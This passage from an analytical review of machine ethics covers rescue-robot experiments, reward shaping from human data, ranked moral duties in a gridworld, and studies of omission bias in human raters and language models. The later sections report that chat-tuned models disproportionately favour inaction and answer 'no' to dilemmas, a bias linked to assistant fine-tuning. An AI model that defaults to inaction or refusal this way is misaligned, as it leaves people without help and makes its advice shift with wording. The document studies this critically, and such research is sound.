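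*On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one of the failures as "really great dithering". A's score favoured neither robot, so A tried to save both at once and reached neither in time. If the pull towards each robot depended on distance in the same way as the pull towards the goal, every point on the line between them would have had the same total, and A would have had no reason to approach one rather than the other. The successes came from noise in the robots' starting positions and times, which sometimes led A to detect one danger first and go to that robot.

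The team deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties, because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide alone between a child and an adult, but a weaker one when the two people are in the same position, since saving either is better than saving neither. Robot A could have chosen at random and kept to its choice. It would have needed a memory to do so, because it recalculated everything each half second, and a new random choice each time would have brought the dithering back.

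Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given a physical robot moral principles. Winfield does not claim that their robot is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

### Learning to help from what people do

Winfield's team wrote the rescue rule by hand. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) wanted designers to specify only the task and let the agent learn to behave ethically from records of what ordinary people do. They assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so the records could come from people with different goals.

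From the records, their method estimates how often people take each action in each situation. It compares these figures with the agent's current policy and adds one of the following terms to the task reward:

- −c_n × D, if people take the action less often than a low threshold τ_n and the agent takes it more often than they do
- +c_p × D, if people take the action more often than a high threshold τ_p and the agent takes it less often than they do
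- 0 in all other cases

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities are from people's and is 0 when they match. Wu and Lin intend the first term for wrongful acts, such as hurting someone, and the second for wrongful omissions, such as passing an injured person. The designer sets c_n and c_p separately, so c_n/c_p looks like the asymmetry weight.

The method sorts actions by how common they are, not by what they cause. Suppose 94% of people stop for an injured person and 2% take each of three ways round. If the method penalises actions rarer than τ_n = 5% and rewards those more common than τ_p = 90%, an agent that usually goes round loses c_n × D, whereas stopping would gain it c_p × D, a difference of (c_n + c_p) × D. When the agent only has to avoid hitting someone, people divide their choices among several safe actions. If none of these passes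 τ_p, the difference between a safe action and a harmful one is only c_n × D. For the same D, failing to help then counts for more than doing harm, and w is c_n/(c_n + c_p), which is below 1.

Wu and Lin tested the method on two driving tasks. In the first, the agent drives faster than the traffic around it, and injured cats lie in some lanes. The task reward subtracts 20 for a collision with a car and adds 0.5 for going straight, but does not account for the cats. The simulated human drivers prioritize avoiding cats over avoiding collisions. In the second task, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the agent rescues them instantly by driving through their positions. Only the human data distinguish this rescue from the same movement in the first task, which would hurt a cat.

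Agents trained with the extra term hit far fewer cats and rescued more people than agents trained on the task reward alone. In both tasks, the number of collisions was about the same with and without the term. In the rescue task, agents trained with the term earned slightly less task reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the lane changes that rescues require. They also found rescuing harder to learn than avoiding, because there are several ways to avoid a cat but only one way to reach a person.

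The "human" data came from simulated people who moved at random and followed ethical rules. In a third task, an agent crosses a room to fetch milk and meets 16 babies, 5 of them crying. The simulated people avoided the quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones, each with 95% probability. The agent comforted more babies than they did because it planned further ahead. Wu and Lin had hoped to spare designers from writing ethical rules, but in these tests they wrote the rules for the simulated people themselves. Real people may be less helpful. If only 40% of them stop for a stranger in trouble, stopping does not pass a high τ_p, and the agent gains nothing by stopping.

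### Ranking rescue above not pushing

In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) designed a gridworld in which the duty to rescue conflicts with the duty not to harm. An agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. A person is also crossing, and the agent could push them into the water by colliding with them. A second person, walking along the far shore, falls in at a dangerous spot and will drown unless the agent arrives in time.

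The agent starts with no moral rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which was a program in the experiments but could be a person. When the agent neglects a duty, the judge tells it the duty and the reason for it, such as "rescue" and "someone is in the water". The agent adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rules it was following. It chooses between conflicting duties at random until it has a ranking for them.

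The duty not to push leaves most moves open, so a filter blocks the dangerous ones and the agent carries on with its delivery. When the agent has a duty to rescue, only one move is open at each step, and a neural network trained to get everyone out of the water as fast as possible takes over to choose it.

The judge in these experiments ranked rescuing above not pushing, the reverse of Foot's usual priority. When the duties conflict, this ranking gives no weight to the harm of pushing someone, as if w were 0. Dargasz defends the ranking by assuming that the judge does not know how long the person in the water can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to knock someone in.

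For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and not pushing. Each row of the table covers 1,000 test episodes. In the last three rows, every episode starts with the two duties in conflict, a collision has a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and drowning is random.

| Agent and setting | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
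| Ranked duties, fixed drowning time | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Combined reward, fixed drowning time | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Ranked duties, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Ranked duties, 11% chance per step | 1,000 | 719 | 458 |
| Ranked duties, 30% chance per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

The 44 pushes in the first row match the 44 episodes in which the agent detected a conflict. The agent with the combined reward pushed nobody because it waited for the bridge to clear, which still left time for the rescue. It also went to the dangerous spot in advance and waited for the walker to fall in. The agent with ranked duties made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

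Dargasz regards the waiting as overfitting, because the agent had learned how long a person takes to drown in one simulation. That knowledge would probably be useless elsewhere. But the 44 pushes also result from how Dargasz defined the duty. If rescuing someone means making the exact move that the rescue network selects, waiting for one step counts as a failure to rescue. A duty to reach the person in time would have allowed the agent to wait, if it could estimate how much time it had.

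In the random settings, the agent follows a fixed ranking that takes no account of probabilities. When the person in the water has a 10% chance of drowning per step, each step of waiting adds at most 10 percentage points to that person's risk. Moving forward has a 50% chance of pushing a second person into the water, but the agent still moved forward. When it pushed someone in, it rescued that person first because the nearer rescue was quicker. When the chance of drowning was 30% per step, the agent pushed someone in more often than it completed a rescue. Dargasz accepts that results like these may turn people against the ranking, and suggests that probabilities should perhaps influence it.

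Even an agent with the right priorities can fail to rescue people. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, the agent with ranked duties usually went to the old spot, and it made only 99 rescues in the 396 episodes where someone was in the water. The agent with the combined reward did worse, with 61 rescues in 791 episodes. Dargasz could repair the first agent by retraining only its rescue network, while the second needed its reward weights recalculated and complete retraining.

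### How much a robot should give up

A full duty to rescue can make a robot abandon its task for little benefit. In one of Dargasz's simulations, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent can go straight to the person or take a slightly longer route past the delivery point. Both types of agent took the direct route. When the agent with the combined reward started next to the delivery point, it walked around that point, probably because making the delivery would have ended the episode before it could earn the reward for the rescue.

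One remedy is to have the agent rescue people only when doing so would set back its other task very little. In the original bridge simulation, Dargasz calculated how heavily the combined reward must weight the moral terms, relative to delivery, for the agent always to put them first. The required weight was 0.53 if every trip began at the usual starting point, but 3.56 if the agent could begin anywhere, including one step from the delivery point. With a weight between these, the agent would turn back for a rescue early in a trip but would sometimes complete a delivery it had almost finished. Dargasz did not report testing such a weight, because the aim was for moral duties always to take priority.

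The rule used by Winfield and colleagues has no such limit. If an action would lower the danger to the human from 4 to 3 and raise the danger to the robot from 0 to 10, the robot would take it, destroying itself to make a minor collision slightly less severe. A designer could require the human's danger to fall by more than k times the rise in the robot's. In the example with the hole, the human's danger falls by 6 and the robot's rises by 4, so the robot would intervene if k were below 1.5.

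A high k is harder to justify for a robot than for a person, since a robot, like Woollard's empty car, has no claim to its own body. But a rescue may harm other people. If a robot carrying urgent medicine stops to rescue someone, the score should include the harm to the waiting patient along with everyone else's.

Limiting the time a robot spends on each rescue does not limit the total. If a delivery robot meets someone every five minutes who needs five minutes of help, each rescue may be within the limit, but the robot will never make a delivery. A daily cap on the time it spends helping would prevent this. However, someone may start to drown after the robot has reached the cap, so a cap is better suited to minor favours than to saving lives.

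Dargasz suggests a more flexible priority order that includes the robot's own task, so that a judge could teach the robot to put a delivery ahead of help that can wait. The thesis also distinguishes preventing a drowning, which has a deadline, from getting someone out of the water eventually, which does not. It leaves both ideas for later work and tests only the order with rescue at the top. Wu and Lin's c_p already limits how much task reward the agent will give up to gain the rescue bonus. But they report results only for the best-performing settings, so their experiments do not show how tightening this limit would change the agent's behaviour.

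People may also not want to be rescued. Dargasz's gridworld treats anyone in the water as needing help, so the agent would drag out a person who had gone for a swim. Robot A predicts that everyone will keep going straight. It would therefore predict danger for a pedestrian walking towards a busy road at 1.4 metres per second when she was still 14 metres away, even if she intended to stop at the kerb. A full duty to rescue can produce interference without any baseline, similar to when a starting-state baseline made agents take sushi away from a diner.

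The robot could first ask whether the person needs help, if there is time and she can answer. Otherwise it needs a threshold like the one for emergency braking. If the penalty is 0.5 for blocking her needlessly and 10 for letting her fall, the robot should step in when the probability that she needs help is above 0.5/10.5, or about 5%. The asymmetry weight applies only to the needless obstruction, which the robot causes, so at w = 3 the threshold rises to 1.5/11.5, or about 13%. A manufacturer that expects the public to blame a robot for standing by may prefer the lower threshold, even though its robots will then get in people's way more often.

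## Learning the asymmetry from human judgments

Wu and Lin's agent learned how to treat people from records of what others did. A designer can instead show people pairs of possible outcomes, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their answers. The designer then doesn't have to write a penalty for causing harm or choose an asymmetry weight. But if the people answering have an omission bias, meaning they judge harm by action more harshly than equal or greater harm by inaction, the reward function may reproduce it.

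Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron studied this bias in a 1991 experiment. Participants judged a hypothetical tennis player who knew that his opponent was allergic to an ingredient in a dish. Most thought it worse for him to recommend the dish than to say nothing while his opponent ordered it.

### From pairs of choices to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two paths, A and B, and a reward model, usually a neural network, learns to give each path a reward R that explains their choices. The Bradley-Terry formula links the two:

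P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time if A's reward is 1 unit higher, and 88% of the time if A's reward is 2 units higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters judge versions of the trailer story in which pulling out injures one cyclist and staying lets the trailer hit n pedestrians. They prefer pulling out 27% of the time when n is 2, 50% when n is 3 and 73% when n is 4. A reward of −3 for pulling out and −n for staying fits these answers, so the reward model has learned an asymmetry weight w of 3. A car trained on this reward will let the trailer hit two people rather than injure one, although no designer chose this behavior.

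The formula uses only the raters' choices, not their reasons. A rater may prefer staying because she thinks a car that pulls out could lose control, or because she wants the car to obey traffic rules, but her answer affects the reward model the same way in either case.

It also represents firm disagreement as indifference. Suppose one rater always pulls out to save two or more people, and another does so only for ten or more. If both judge the same pairs, their answers split evenly at every n from 2 to 9. The fitted rewards for staying and pulling out are then equal in those cases, even though each rater firmly prefers one action.

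### Two hundred collisions and two raters

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues trained a driving policy this way and concluded that it had learned omission bias from its raters. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a car cannot avoid a collision by braking. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The policy chooses once per scenario whether to keep going straight, swerve left or swerve right. The 40 features match those available in the CARLA simulator, but the team did not run the scenarios there.

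A rulebook gives each scenario two correct answers. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is going straight in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer is always to go straight. The team used the Kantian version only to check that the training software worked, since a policy can get every answer right without using any information about the scenario.

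Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of paths and chose the more ethically appropriate one. The reward model learned from these choices, and the policy learned from a weighted sum:

total reward = 0.3 × basic safety reward + 0.7 × learned reward + λ × explicit ethical reward

The last term contains the only asymmetry the designers wrote by hand. In its Kantian form, it gives −100 for a swerve that injures anyone and 0 otherwise, however many people the car hits by going straight. The designers limit the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so it can shift the total by at most 2.1 in either direction, too little to outweigh the penalty. Unlike an ordinary asymmetry weight, the penalty is also the same whether the swerve injures one person or ten.

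Mbrice and colleagues describe the penalty as a ban on using people as a means. But a pedestrian in the path of a swerve contributes nothing to the rescue, so the rule is closer to a ban on causing harm, with going straight as the default action. λ was 0 by default and the team reports no separate test of the penalty, so any asymmetry in the trained policy had to come from something other than the penalty.

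After 2 million training steps with the learned reward, the policy gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the reward model and trained the policy on a reward from the environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They attribute the difference to the raters. They say the raters consistently preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have hurt fewer people, and that the policy learned ethics as people practise it.

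### Other explanations for the 42.5%

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 42.5% is the result on 40 test scenarios (17 correct answers) and the 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. With so few test scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 58%. The gap is still large enough to suggest that something went wrong when the team added the learned reward.

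Across all 200 scenarios, the policy never swerved left, but it did swerve right. This does not look much like omission bias, because a dislike of intervening gives no reason to treat the two directions differently. If the test scenarios had the same mix of answers as the full set, going straight was correct in about 12 of them, swerving left in 20 and swerving right in 8. To choose correctly in 17 scenarios without ever swerving left, the policy must have swerved right in at least five of those eight, so it was quite willing to swerve right to reduce casualties.

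Raters might have had a reason to avoid the left, such as the risk of meeting oncoming traffic, but that would be a concern about consequences. The policy might also have stopped trying left swerves early in training and never learned when they were useful.

Self-sacrifice does not fit the theory either, because a rater who rewards steering into a wall to spare a pedestrian is rewarding an action, not inaction. The rulebook counts only pedestrians, so a sacrifice that spared them would usually have matched the utilitarian answer. The team says the policy departed from that answer in favour of self-sacrifice in about half of the scenarios, but does not explain which of the three actions counts as self-sacrifice. The correct answer is to swerve left in half of the scenarios, so a policy that never swerves left will be wrong at least that often.

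Overfitting could also explain the result. The team's graph shows the learned reward levelling off while performance by the utilitarian standard keeps falling, which they attribute in the caption to "reward model overfitting to human preference noise". They had already tried to limit overfitting by updating the reward model every 50 rounds of policy training instead of every 10. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they deny that the result is an artefact of model failure. The graph fits either explanation, because performance would also fall if the reward model had correctly learned the views of raters who rejected the utilitarian standard.

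The raters' original choices would be better evidence. The paper does not report how many pairs they compared, how often they agreed or how often they preferred going straight. A fairer test would put equal numbers of people in each direction and repeat every scenario with left and right swapped. Raters with an omission bias should favour going straight in both versions. The team could also check whether the reward model predicts choices it was not trained on. Omission bias remains one of several possible explanations, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that two raters cannot show what people generally prefer.

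### What larger surveys find

The Moral Machine, an online platform, collected 40 million decisions about dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles, in ten languages and from 233 countries and territories. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports a weak preference for inaction among the results. A reward model trained on such answers would probably learn a w, the weight on harm done relative to harm not prevented, only slightly above 1. That might decide between two equal groups but would rarely outweigh an additional life.

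The format may also have created some of the preferences it measured, because visitors had to choose one group or the other. When other researchers let people answer that a car should treat both groups equally, that was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In real driving, it is rarely certain exactly whom a car will hit. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) report two experiments in which a total of 1,638 participants judged collisions with uncertain outcomes. The paper's subtitle describes the result as "a preference for defaults", where the default is to stay in the lane.

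A preference for staying in the lane may also come from caution about uncertain risks rather than omission bias. Suppose staying in the lane has a 50% chance of hitting someone, while the chance for a swerve could be anything from 20% to 80%. A cautious person might stay in the lane because its risk is known, even if she thinks causing harm and failing to prevent it are equally bad. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1990 that uncertainty about a vaccine's risk made people more reluctant to use it. A reward model whose inputs leave out this uncertainty would fit the whole preference as a penalty for swerving.

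The vaccination research also shows that the way a question is asked can greatly affect the answers. Ritov and Baron reported that many people were reluctant to give a vaccine that could cause death, even when the disease was more dangerous. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later found that most people would vaccinate, and argued that the earlier format had confused participants by asking them to fill in the highest risk they would accept.

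People may also expect different things of machines and humans. In a 2015 experiment about a runaway train, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people expected a robot more than a human to sacrifice one person for several, and blamed the robot more if it did not. If raters judge the same way, w depends on whether they are asked about a human or a robot. Raters asked what a human driver should do might split evenly when swerving into one person would save three, and the car would learn a w of 3. If raters asked about a robot split evenly at two, the car would learn a w of 2.

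However, blame does not directly measure w, the weight of harm done relative to harm not prevented. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people blame driverless cars more than human drivers for identical harm, and that language models share this tendency. If people blame a machine twice as much for everything, w stays the same. It falls only if blame increases by a larger factor for failing to act than for acting.

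Trolley problems also make it difficult to tell why someone chose inaction. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* acknowledges that classic dilemmas cannot measure a general preference for inaction. A person who refuses to divert the trolley may be following a rule against killing or may simply dislike intervening. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model, a statistical model that separately estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and general preference for inaction. To use it, researchers need some dilemmas in which the moral rule requires action. The collision scenarios of Mbrice and colleagues contain none, because the Kantian rule always requires going straight, which is also the inactive choice.

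### Language models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so a designer might ask a language model to compare the paths instead. Researchers have proposed replacing people with such models in psychology experiments. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that the models usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas, and more strongly than people did.

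The first study compared 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. It used 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which a person's own interest conflicted with the common good, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

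The second study, with 474 people, replicated the omission bias and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the question was reworded. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

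Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that training a model to be a polite assistant also makes it favour inaction, but the comparison covered only one model family, so the result may not hold for others.

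Later models do not all behave this way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that, in 1,000 trials each, GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in the trolley problem 41.5% of the time and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, 99.2% of the time. For pushing a man off a footbridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. A designer who replaced one model with the other as a rater could therefore get a very different w.

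Asking for comparisons instead of yes-or-no answers would avoid the bias towards "no", but not every effect of wording. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the models' answers.

### Saying no twice

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of questions in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, the reader has hit a deer with a car, and the deer is suffering. In the first question, a friend is waiting for permission to put the deer down, and the reader is asked whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the reader is asked whether to stop the friend. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer yes and then no, and someone who does not should answer no and then yes. The team counts two noes as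 omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

The team started with 680 difficult dilemmas and had a language model play five philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept only the dilemmas where at least two of these characters consistently wanted opposite outcomes. The table gives the results for the 13 models tested.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
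| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
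| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

In the three model families with two sizes, the larger model answered no to both questions less often. None of the 13 models is among the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to the models a designer would use now. The rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas. The first eight models averaged about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 12% on a sample of those the team had rejected.

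Answering "no" to both versions of a question may also reflect the separate bias towards the word "no". In both versions of every question, "no" means not intervening, so the test cannot distinguish that bias from a preference for inaction. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help, because a model that favours inaction should then answer "yes".

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the first eight models. The table shows the average results.

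| Prompt | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Argue against the first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the opposite default | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

The two prompts that made omission bias worse both asked for a tentative answer before any further reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models first said no and then defended that answer. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but some of the improvement only replaced one inconsistency with another. Of 517 cases in which a model had said no to both questions, 270 became consistent, 174 did not change and 73 changed to yes on both. The averages also don't show that asking Llama 3.1 8B to state a principle before answering raised its rate of answering no to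 both questions from 49.1% to 89.6%.

### Correcting the bias or respecting it

A person who thinks that caused harm matters more can also consistently answer no to both "Will you start this plan?" and "Will you stop it?" Suppose the plan would harm one person by 1 unit, and abandoning it would harm another by 2 units. With caused harm weighted at w = 3, starting the plan scores −3 and not starting it scores −2, so the person wouldn't start it. If the plan is already about to go ahead, and stopping it counts as causing the second person's harm, stopping it scores −6 and letting it continue scores −1, so the person wouldn't stop it either.

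At w = 1.5, the answers would be yes and then no, which the test counts as consistent. This person says no twice whenever the larger harm is less than w times the smaller one. The test therefore treats answering no twice as a bias, even though Foot's and Quinn's views of harm would lead one to expect it. Lee and colleagues state that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

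In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that correcting an inaction bias is itself a moral choice. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn left and hit one instead. A car with an inaction bias goes straight. Neither that bias nor training the car to turn is neutral. They suggest that designers could keep the biases that work well in practice, but point out that someone must then decide what working well means.

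The argument applies equally to leaving a bias in place, so it is not a reason to keep one. It does mean that even an unbiased rater has a moral view. Comparing people and machines does not settle what that view should be. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) found that language models often avoided direct personal harm, and that both people and models often judged inaction immoral.

The case for correcting a model is strongest when its answers change for reasons nobody would defend, such as whether a question uses the word "stay" or "leave". The results from Llama 3.1 also weaken the case for preserving a chatbot's preference for inaction, because fine-tuning seems to have produced it. A designer who wants a car to reflect people's moral views has no reason to copy an exaggerated version of them. Maximilian Maier, who worked on the Llama 3.1 comparison, told Dolan that developers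 should test directly for inconsistent answers, because asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases.

The case is weaker when raters would stand by their answers after seeing both versions of a question. Cheung and colleagues warn that the intuitions of ordinary people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI", but applying that warning requires an argument about which intuitions are mistaken. Even raters who are right that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it may misapply the distinction to a car. If Woollard is right that a moving car does harm when it runs someone over, the distinction doesn't support a preference for staying in the lane.

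Mbrice and colleagues ask whether human feedback is the right tool when a designer wants a car to follow a particular moral theory. A hand-written reward table is simpler for that purpose. A designer who wants to learn from people but keep control of the asymmetry could fit a reward with one coefficient for caused harm and another for unprevented harm. If the coefficients came out at −3 and −1, the designer would see that w was 3 and could keep it or change it. The reward model in *The Ethical Decision Head* turns 45 numbers describing the scenario and the action into a single score, so any asymmetry it learned is hard to find or adjust.
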